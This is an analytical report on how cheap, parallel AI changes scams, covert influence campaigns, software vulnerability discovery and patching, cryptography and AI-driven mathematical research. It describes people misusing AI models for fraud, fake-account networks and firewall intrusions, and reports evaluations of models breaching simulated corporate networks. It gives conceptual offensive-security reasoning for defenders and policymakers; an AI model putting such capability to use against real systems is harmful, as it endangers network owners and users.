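The AI-related figure, 2% of losses, is probably too low, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. The FBI concludes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved. All 34 of the recent insiders in the romance-scam study used AI daily, which is hard to reconcile with such a small share. But the figure may also include complaints where AI played only a small part, and some of those frauds would have succeeded without it. Because it measures how often victims mention AI, it is a poor guide to how much money AI has helped criminals steal.

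The growth in total losses doesn't settle the matter either. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), puts reported fraud losses at over $6 billion in 2021, nearly $9 billion in 2022, over $12 billion in 2024 and $15.9 billion in 2025. The first increase was about as steep as any since, and it came almost entirely before ChatGPT was released in late November 2022. The FTC attributes the longer trend largely to a sharp rise in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more. That fits drawn-out scams better than mass emails, but it doesn't show whether people or AI wrote the messages.

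Official complaints also miss most fraud. Gallup estimates that scams cost American adults about $68 billion in 2025, over four times the FTC's total for reported losses. The FTC has estimated that the cost in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Because the total is so uncertain, a large increase due to AI could go unnoticed for some time.

### One operator who appears as many people

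People tend to take an opinion they hear from many strangers as a sign of what the public thinks. An influence operation may therefore need the public to believe in a thousand false people, while a scam needs each target to believe in only one. In the past, operators had to hire staff to run that many identities. If one employee can manage ten convincing accounts, a thousand accounts take a hundred employees. Each of them needs wages and may talk to a journalist. With AI, one person could direct all thousand accounts without that staff.

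A thousand accounts that all express their operator's view have a correlation of 1, the extreme case in the formula for the effective number of judgements, so they count as one opinion. A reader who doesn't know about the operator will mistake them for a thousand independent opinions.

Suppose 500 accounts complain over a month that a new tram line will ruin their street. Each account has a name, a job and photos of a dog. A moderator who reads any one post will find an ordinary complaint that may even be true. The deception is that one person is posing as 500, and a moderator can discover this only by comparing accounts. Reading more posts one at a time, or using a cleverer moderator, would not help much.

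Platforms need software to compare accounts, since a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. Crude campaigns were easy to spot because they posted identical text, but AI can word every post differently. The FBI describes the same technique in investment fraud, where scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Platforms can still look for accounts that act at the same times or repeatedly support one another. But members of a real residents' association may also post similar complaints on the same evening after a meeting, so a platform that removes every coordinated group will silence some real people.

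In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt to the communities they enter. Such agents could imitate how people behave in a group and make a fringe view look like a consensus. The researchers base this warning on earlier research, with no new experiment, and do not regard the outcome as settled.

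Something close to this has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran over 100 false accounts for several clients. The operator used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share real users' posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seems to have wanted lasting relationships more than a large audience.

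### Whether anyone is persuaded

Sceptics argue that an influence operation would gain little from producing a thousand times as many posts, because it was not limited by a lack of posts. They say that people already see more political material than they can read and distrust strangers, and that those who seek out propaganda mostly agree with it.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) compared surveys of American Twitter users with the posts those users could have seen from Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran a covert campaign during the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on openly political advertising and found small effects regardless of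 the message, the sender or the audience.

These studies concern posts and advertisements, but an AI can also hold a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British participants. Talking with an AI changed people's views 41 to 52% more than reading a short persuasive message from it. A month later, 36 to 42% of the change remained.

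Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the person or using a larger model made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to make more factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate. An operator may therefore not need the most capable model, only one that can quickly produce relevant claims, whether or not they are true.

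*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) makes a stronger claim, as its title indicates. If the claim is correct, AI is already better than human experts at this task, and the number of conversations it can hold adds to that advantage.

These findings answer only part of the sceptics' case. They make it hard to argue that people will not trust or listen to an AI once they are talking to it, but the participants had already agreed to have a conversation. A campaign would first have to find people willing to discuss tax policy with a stranger. The romance-scam trial has the same limitation, since its volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner.

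Reach matters much less to a scammer than to a political campaign. Suppose an AI contacts a million people, 1% of them agree to talk, and it succeeds with 3% of those, or 300 people. A scammer who takes $2,000 from each earns $600,000, which leaves a profit of $100,000 after $500,000 of computing costs. A campaign that changes 300 votes in a million would change the result of only an extremely close election. The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger for influence operations than for fraud.

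An influence operation can succeed without changing many minds. A council may drop a tram line because it believes that hundreds of residents object, even if no resident has changed their view. A journalist may report a "backlash" for the same reason. Studies that ask individual voters about their opinions would miss both effects, and there is little good evidence on how often they occur.

The campaigns that AI companies have exposed fit the sceptics' account so far. OpenAI's *Disrupting Deceptive Uses of AI by Covert Influence Operations* (2024) covers five campaigns and finds no sign that the company's models meaningfully increased their audiences. The commercial service that Anthropic exposed a year later also had no viral success. But companies can report only the campaigns they catch, and they may miss more skilful ones that look like ordinary public opinion.

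### Oversight from outside

When the operator of an AI is the adversary, oversight falls to the companies whose services he uses, and each sees only part of what he does. According to the FBI, the scammer in a typical investment scam makes contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app and soon moves the conversation to a messaging service. The victim then sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading site. The company that supplies the AI may see friendly messages without knowing who receives them. The dating platform sees only a short conversation, and the bank sees a customer buying cryptocurrency. Half of all scams in Gallup's survey used at least two means of communication.

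Checking the conversation alone does little to detect fraud. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam dialogues through three widely used content filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of them. Asking about somebody's day is harmless, and a filter that blocked such questions would also block most conversations between friends.

If one contact in 200 succeeds, each theft takes $2,000 and each contact costs $0.50, the profit formula implies that these companies would have to stop 95% of the thefts to remove the profit. No single company is likely to manage that. But if the AI provider, the platform and the bank each independently stopped 63% of the thefts that reached them, only about 5% would get through. Assuming independence is probably optimistic, because a scam that looks like a real friendship may fool all three. The bank at least has different evidence from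 the other two, such as whether the customer has paid this recipient before.

Companies can also make each contact more expensive. Phishers need new web domains because spam filters block overused ones, but Heiding and colleagues estimate that these domains add only about one cent per email. In the example, the extra cost would have to reach $9.50 per contact to matter. Requiring proof that a distinct person is behind each account, which a later section covers, could raise the cost much further.

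Platforms do not always gain by acting against fraud. According to a Reuters investigation cited by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), Meta, the owner of Facebook, projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Reuters also reported that Meta told staff not to take action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. Meta has called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive. Even if the true share is much smaller, a platform that earns money from scammers' advertisements and does not repay the victims has little incentive to check those advertisements closely.

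Regulators have tried to change that incentive. The FTC says pursuing scammers abroad is difficult and expensive, so it prioritizes cases against companies in the United States that help them. In 2025, for example, the payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle allegations that it had given foreign technical-support scammers access to American customers' cards. This approach works equally well whether a person or an AI talks to the victims, because scammers need a way to collect the money in either case.

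Someone also has to combine the reports that different organisations receive. In Gallup's survey, 79% of victims told at least one organisation about the scam, most often a bank, but only 13% told the FTC or federal police. Banks, platforms and AI providers could share more information, including a list of suspicious accounts, so that each company could protect its customers from accounts the others had found. But this would give more companies access to private messages and payments, most of them innocent, and a mistaken entry on the list could shut an honest person out of several services at once.

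When someone runs a fraud or influence operation using a downloaded model on his own hardware, the AI provider never sees the conversations and can't help find him. Platforms and banks have to find him from the accounts he uses and the money he moves.

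## Vulnerability discovery

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that lets someone do things its owner never meant to allow, such as reading other people's files. Someone looking for a vulnerability can run the program on their own computer and often see at once whether an attempt worked, whereas a scammer has to wait for a victim to respond. Failed attempts use few resources and alert nobody, so an AI of modest skill can find serious flaws by trying very many times.

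### Many attempts, one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the probability *p* that an attempt finds a vulnerability is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success and 3,000 have a 95% chance. When *p* is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt needs a tenth as many, so the owner of a weaker model can make up the difference by running ten times as many copies. If an attempt takes an hour, one copy needs 125 days to make 3,000 attempts, while 3,000 copies need an hour.

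Repetition makes a large difference even at much higher success rates. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same 30% chance, nine attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success.

That calculation can be badly wrong if the attempts are not independent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 30% of the time on challenges of medium difficulty. If it had a 30% chance at each challenge, ten attempts at each would solve about 97% of them. But if it could always solve three in ten and never the others, ten attempts would still solve only 30%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because copies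 of one model share blind spots. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and extra copies don't help with a problem that each copy has no chance of solving.

Repetition also depends on a verifier. Without one, somebody has to read 3,000 results to find the three good ones. An imperfect verifier may not help enough, since one that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would pass about 30 worthless results along with the three good ones.

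Software flaws suit this method because a test can confirm many of them. For example, a file may crash the program whenever someone opens it. Other flaws cause no such failure. A shop's website may run without errors while showing one customer another customer's invoices, and only someone who knows what the shop intended can tell that this is wrong.

The formula also fits a private search much better than an attack on a live network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm and lead the defenders to block the next one.

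### From discovery to repair

Finding a flaw in a program protects users only once they have a corrected version. Someone first has to *triage* the possible flaw, which means checking whether it is real, how serious it is and whether anyone has already reported it. The program's maintainers then write a *patch*, a change that removes the flaw, and users install it. Much software is *open source*, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code, and its maintainers are often volunteers.

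AI has sped up discovery far more than the later steps. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which lets organisations responsible for critical software use its Mythos models to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month or so. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

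The total has since grown much larger. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic counts at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from the project between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic based the count on a survey of some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

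Outsiders cannot check most of these figures. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may find and fix flaws in their own software without telling anyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details, and that almost none of the flaws had patches.

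The open-source scans are easier to follow. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
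| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them that way. Of the findings that the firms confirmed, fewer than a third had reached maintainers after review. Anthropic calls human triage the bottleneck.

The gap between candidates and patches is still widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 26,153 candidates as of 8 September, so Claude added nearly 12,000 in eight weeks. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in early September. That is about 215 new candidates and four new patches a day. At four patches a day, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the flaws that Anthropic has already reported.

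This projection is too pessimistic. Maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and many of the reports are more recent than that. Some reports will turn out to be duplicates or to describe flaws not worth fixing, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, maintainers would have to patch flaws many times faster to keep pace with the reports, let alone with the candidates that nobody has reviewed.

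VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes in the list of individual findings that Anthropic publishes beside the dashboard. It also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two of them. This suggests that most of the flaws were less useful to attackers than the early publicity implied, but it is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with the same model, because Anthropic was trying to get the flaws fixed before attackers learned of them.

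### Maintainers and their inboxes

Maintainers face review saturation too, and it gets worse when projects pay for reports.

A *bug bounty* is a reward for reporting a valid flaw. If a project pays $1,000 and a report takes a day of skilled work to write, few people will write one unless they think the flaw is real. But if an AI can write a plausible report for ten cents, the sender breaks even when one report in 10,000 earns the reward. Unlike a flaw-finder that uses a verifier, the sender doesn't need to check the reports, because the maintainers check them for free.

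The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped their bug bounty at the end of January 2026. According to LWN, a Linux news site, the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, had first tried other ways to deter worthless reports. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little, but too many worthless reports still came in.

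Stenberg did not think AI itself was the problem. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send bad reports, but it may also have discouraged good ones. The project moved its security reports to a different website at the same time, then decided within a month that the move was a mistake, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026).

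Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the reports maintainers receive have since gone from mostly junk to high quality. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings without human review to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

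The first results at curl were poor. VulnCheck counts 34 published reports from the service. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they may be using a different standard. They count a bug as real even if a project's maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because ordinary use of the program never reaches the faulty code. Curl is also only one project, and people had already searched its code thoroughly.

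Claude and the maintainers also judge severity differently. Garrity reports that, among the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A crash can verify that a bug exists, but it doesn't show how urgently the bug needs fixing.

True reports also take maintainers time to handle. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Better accuracy removes the time wasted on false reports but doesn't shorten the work on true ones.

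The people who catalogue vulnerabilities have fallen behind as well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add details such as a flaw's severity and the products it affects. Security staff use these details to decide which flaws to fix first. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

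AI cannot be the main cause of that backlog, which was already a problem in early 2024, before models were good at finding vulnerabilities. At the beginning of 2025, they still found fewer than 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, compared with over 85% in 2026. The database now also has to process the vulnerabilities that AI finds.

Large companies also have backlogs. Zorz (2026), in *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*, describes a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of the large firms shelved or closed unconfirmed findings. That may be a sensible use of limited time if most of those findings are false, but it also means that nobody will fix the real ones.

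### Repairing faster, and installing the repairs

Organisations with enough staff and control over their own code can repair flaws much faster than volunteers. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. In its first three weeks, a tool that Anthropic sells to companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to help patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the main reason for the difference is that companies can fix their own code directly, without reporting to a volunteer and waiting for a reply.

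AI could help volunteers write patches too, but someone still has to check them. A patch for a flaw in how a program reads image files may stop the crash but also prevent the program from opening old photographs. The Hacker News cites work by two security companies, 1Password and Veracode, showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks. An automated test can confirm that the crash is gone, but only a good set of other tests, or a careful reader, can show that the rest of the program still works.

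Installing a patch can take longer than writing it. A phone may install an update overnight, but a hospital has to check that the update won't disable its scanners, and a factory may have to stop production. Some devices never receive updates at all. In the meantime, attackers can study the patch for clues about where the flaw was. People conventionally wait around 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. This delay protects users less if attackers can use AI to work out the flaw for themselves, and GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox cost only about $1,000 each.

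### Many targets and little skill

Attackers can benefit from AI's scale without discovering new vulnerabilities. Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical skill. Between January and February 2026, they used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries. They exploited weak passwords and other basic security lapses, but no flaws in the firewalls themselves.

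When the attackers met a well-defended target, they generally moved on to another. AI let them try enough targets to find many careless ones, but it did not make them skilled enough to defeat a competent defender. The formula for repeated attempts applies here to attempts on many victims rather than on one program, with a successful login confirming that an attempt had worked. Ordinary precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity as well as a password, would have stopped much of the campaign.

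### A hardened network in a few hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute built the network, Zero Energy, with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview beat in April and with no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, a difference that the number of copies cannot explain.

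EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault in the test equipment stopped its last run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the model's fastest time as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50.

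The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that a member of the public would face when using the released model. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company's security team would have had at least five hours to notice the intruder and cut it off.

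Even so, both models did more than match a competent professional. They did original security research during the test, and a professional working alone would not usually expect to break into a hardened network in an afternoon, let alone every time. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

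Such a model no longer needs thousands of attempts on one target, so its copies can attack different targets. At $168 per run, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

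Defenders can use the same models to search for the same flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, greater investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other. The defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can then use the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, which on average number

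100 × *q*(1 − *q*).

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each independently find 10% of them, the attacker has 9 to use. If both find 50%, the attacker has 25, but at 90% the number falls to 9, and at 99% it is about 1. More searching helps the attacker at first because the defender has missed most of the flaws the attacker finds, but eventually the defender misses very few.

The attacker may need only one flaw, so the defender may have to find nearly all of them before the program is safe. New code also brings new flaws, which can keep both sides in the early part of the curve.

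The larger problem is that defenders don't fix everything they find. If they fix only a share *f*, the attacker has 100 × *q*(1 − *fq*) usable flaws. When *f* is below a half, this number keeps rising as both sides search harder. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. At that rate, if each side found 90% of the flaws, the attacker would have about 80 to use, compared with 9 if defenders fixed everything they found. The real share should rise as maintainers work through recent reports, but finding more flaws won't be enough to get defenders to the point where further searching reduces the number the attacker can use.

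Similarity between models partly helps the defender. If both sides use copies of one model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the attacker is less likely to have one that the defender missed. There is some evidence of this overlap in Anthropic's findings, since more than 1,600 were duplicates and maintainers had patched at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. But overlap protects users only if the defender searches first and the fix reaches them in time. Restricting access to the strongest models, which a later section covers, can give defenders that head start. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes one such scheme for vetted security teams.

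#### Proofs for 123 libraries

Defenders can use *formal verification* to prove that a whole class of flaws is absent, instead of searching for flaws one at a time. A programmer states exactly what a program must never do and writes a mathematical proof that it never does it, which another program checks. Formal verification has traditionally been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

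In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem, sometimes after fixing bugs that prevented a proof. The proof checker is a far better verifier than a crash because it covers every case that the proof describes.

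This is good evidence for the second half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. An attacker gains nothing from a million more attempts to find a flaw that a proof rules out. But each proof has limits. One shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. It doesn't rule out other kinds of flaw, such as the one in the website that shows customers each other's invoices. Somebody also has to decide what to prove, and a proof of the wrong property may give users false confidence.

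Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 open-source projects, more than five times the number of libraries with proofs. Much of the world's software is not open source, and its owners would have to do the work themselves.

#### A weakness in encryption

Encryption is harder to defend, because repairs can take years even when defenders find the weakness first. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found these while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

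The newer US post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers, are already available as a replacement. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect them. The companies brought forward their own switch to these standards, but even they expect to finish only in the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had already urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change.

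Organisations with less money and expertise will probably take longer. A maintainer can often repair an ordinary flaw by changing a few lines of code, but both ends of a connection have to support a new form of encryption before either can use it. A bank may have to replace card readers, old servers and software from suppliers that no longer exist. It may first have to find out where it uses the old encryption.

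A later switch also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and read it once a practical attack becomes available. Since the companies named no algorithms, outsiders can't tell how much stored traffic is at risk. Withholding the names makes an attack harder to copy, but capable rivals still learn from the announcement that there is something to find. A government with its own strong model now has more reason to run many copies on the problem.

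## Automated research

Looking for a weakness in encryption is one kind of research, and companies now use AI for many others. If a laboratory with ten researchers added 10,000 copies of an AI, each as good as one of those researchers, it would make discoveries less than a thousand times as fast. Some copies would repeat what others had already tried, and all of them would have to wait for experiments and for people's decisions.

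A simple way to allow for the repetition is to count *N* researchers working at the same time as

effective researchers = *N*<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *k* is between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.5, 10,000 copies count as 100, and the laboratory needs four times as many copies to double its progress. If *k* is 0.7, they count as about 630. The right value is uncertain and surely differs between fields.

Suppose there are 100 promising ideas and each copy picks one at random. A hundred copies would try only about 63 of them, because many would pick the same idea as another copy. A second hundred would add only 23 more. Copies of the same model may do even worse, since they tend to pick the same ideas. But a coordinator who gave each copy a different idea could cover all 100 with the first hundred copies, so *k* depends partly on how well somebody organises the work.

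Faster thinking avoids this duplication. A researcher who works ten times as fast can finish with one idea and use the result to choose the next. If *k* is 0.5, that researcher gets as much done as 100 copies working at normal speed. The advantage is greatest when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof.

### The human share of the work

Waiting sets a limit that neither more copies nor faster ones can get past. *Amdahl's law*, which comes from computing, gives the speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as they did,

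speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose a project takes people 100 days. AI does 90 days' worth of the work 50 times as fast, in 1.8 days. People still spend 10 days choosing the problem, approving experiments and judging the results. The project now takes 11.8 days, which is 8.5 times as fast, and human work takes up 85% of that time.

| Who does the work | Human days | AI days | Total | Speed-up |
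|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| AI does 90%, 50 times as fast | 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| AI does 90%, 100 times as fast | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| AI does 95%, 50 times as fast | 5 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| AI does everything, 50 times as fast | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

Doubling the AI's speed saves less than a day, while halving the time spent on human judgement saves almost five. Dropping the ten days of human judgement would have shortened the project by 10% before the laboratory used AI, but would shorten it by 85% now. People have become the main cause of delay, even if they are as careful and useful as ever, and a rival that also gives their work to the AI will finish about six times as fast.

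Saving time is worthwhile only if the results are still good. Those ten days include the choice of what to study, and a quick answer to a pointless question has little value. Some delays also aren't caused by people. Trusting the AI more wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes. A laboratory can keep the AI busy by starting other projects while the first waits for a decision, but then the reviewers limit total output. If every project needs ten days of a reviewer's time, ten reviewers can finish at most one project a day, however fast the AI is.

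Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed. The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. It is a better guide to how much code needs review. An engineer who spent an hour a day checking code in 2024 would need eight hours to check eight times as much with the same care.

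### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics is the field where judging research has the best chance of keeping pace with producing it, because a proof checker can verify the results, as in formal verification. The checker tests every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, even if the proof is too long or tedious for a person to read.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results on about one in eleven. A referee who spent two weeks on each manuscript would need about 28 years to read them all.

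OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An AI that writes papers faster than people can read them can build on its own mistakes before anyone notices.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena project to formalise mathematics. The roughly 400 manuscripts without any Lean code still depended on ordinary reading.

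A proof checker settles whether a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to read the statement and its definitions to see whether they mean what the paper claims. If a definition is accidentally so strict that nothing satisfies it, every claim about all such objects is true because no counterexample exists. The checker will accept a proof of such a claim, although mathematicians learn nothing from it.

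With OpenAI's manuscripts, the mismatch was often simpler. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the Xena post which finds that, for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that it does.

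A reader should also check that the code has no unproved placeholders or extra axioms. According to Xena, nobody had systematically run such tests on OpenAI's release as of mid-November. The checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since repaired, that let a bogus proof pass. All these checks take much less work than refereeing 722 papers, but they need people who understand the mathematics.

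### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents working under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete machine-checked proof.

The proof has 13 million lines. Reading it at ten seconds per line would take about 18 years of full-time work, but nobody has to. A mathematician can take a minute to read the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, and Anthropic reports that a separate program confirmed that the proof's statement matches it. Anthropic also reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

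The agents produced about six billion tokens. At the earlier estimate of 240,000 tokens per day of human thought, that is about a century of working days. Finishing this work in 11 days required more than adding agents. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that early attempts failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. The agents succeeded using Prove2Me, a platform that divides a large theorem into small ones and records the connections between them. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems with it.

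A proof checker also verified each small theorem separately. It rejected failed proofs at once, so the other agents did not build on them. Most large projects lack this advantage. A team of agents writing a history of the Ottoman Empire could divide the work into 29,500 questions just as easily, but no program could identify the wrong answers.

Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalisation can now do. That seems fair, because the theorem was already known to be true and the agents had a published proof to follow, which Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies as a 1995 account of Wiles's argument. The project is good evidence that many copies can carry out a plan quickly, but weaker evidence that they can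 devise one.

AI has since produced important new proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean code and has passed independent checks, but still has no complete explanation for human readers. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the theorem before they understand why it is true. That is enough if they only want to use the result, but they usually read proofs to learn methods that might solve other problems.

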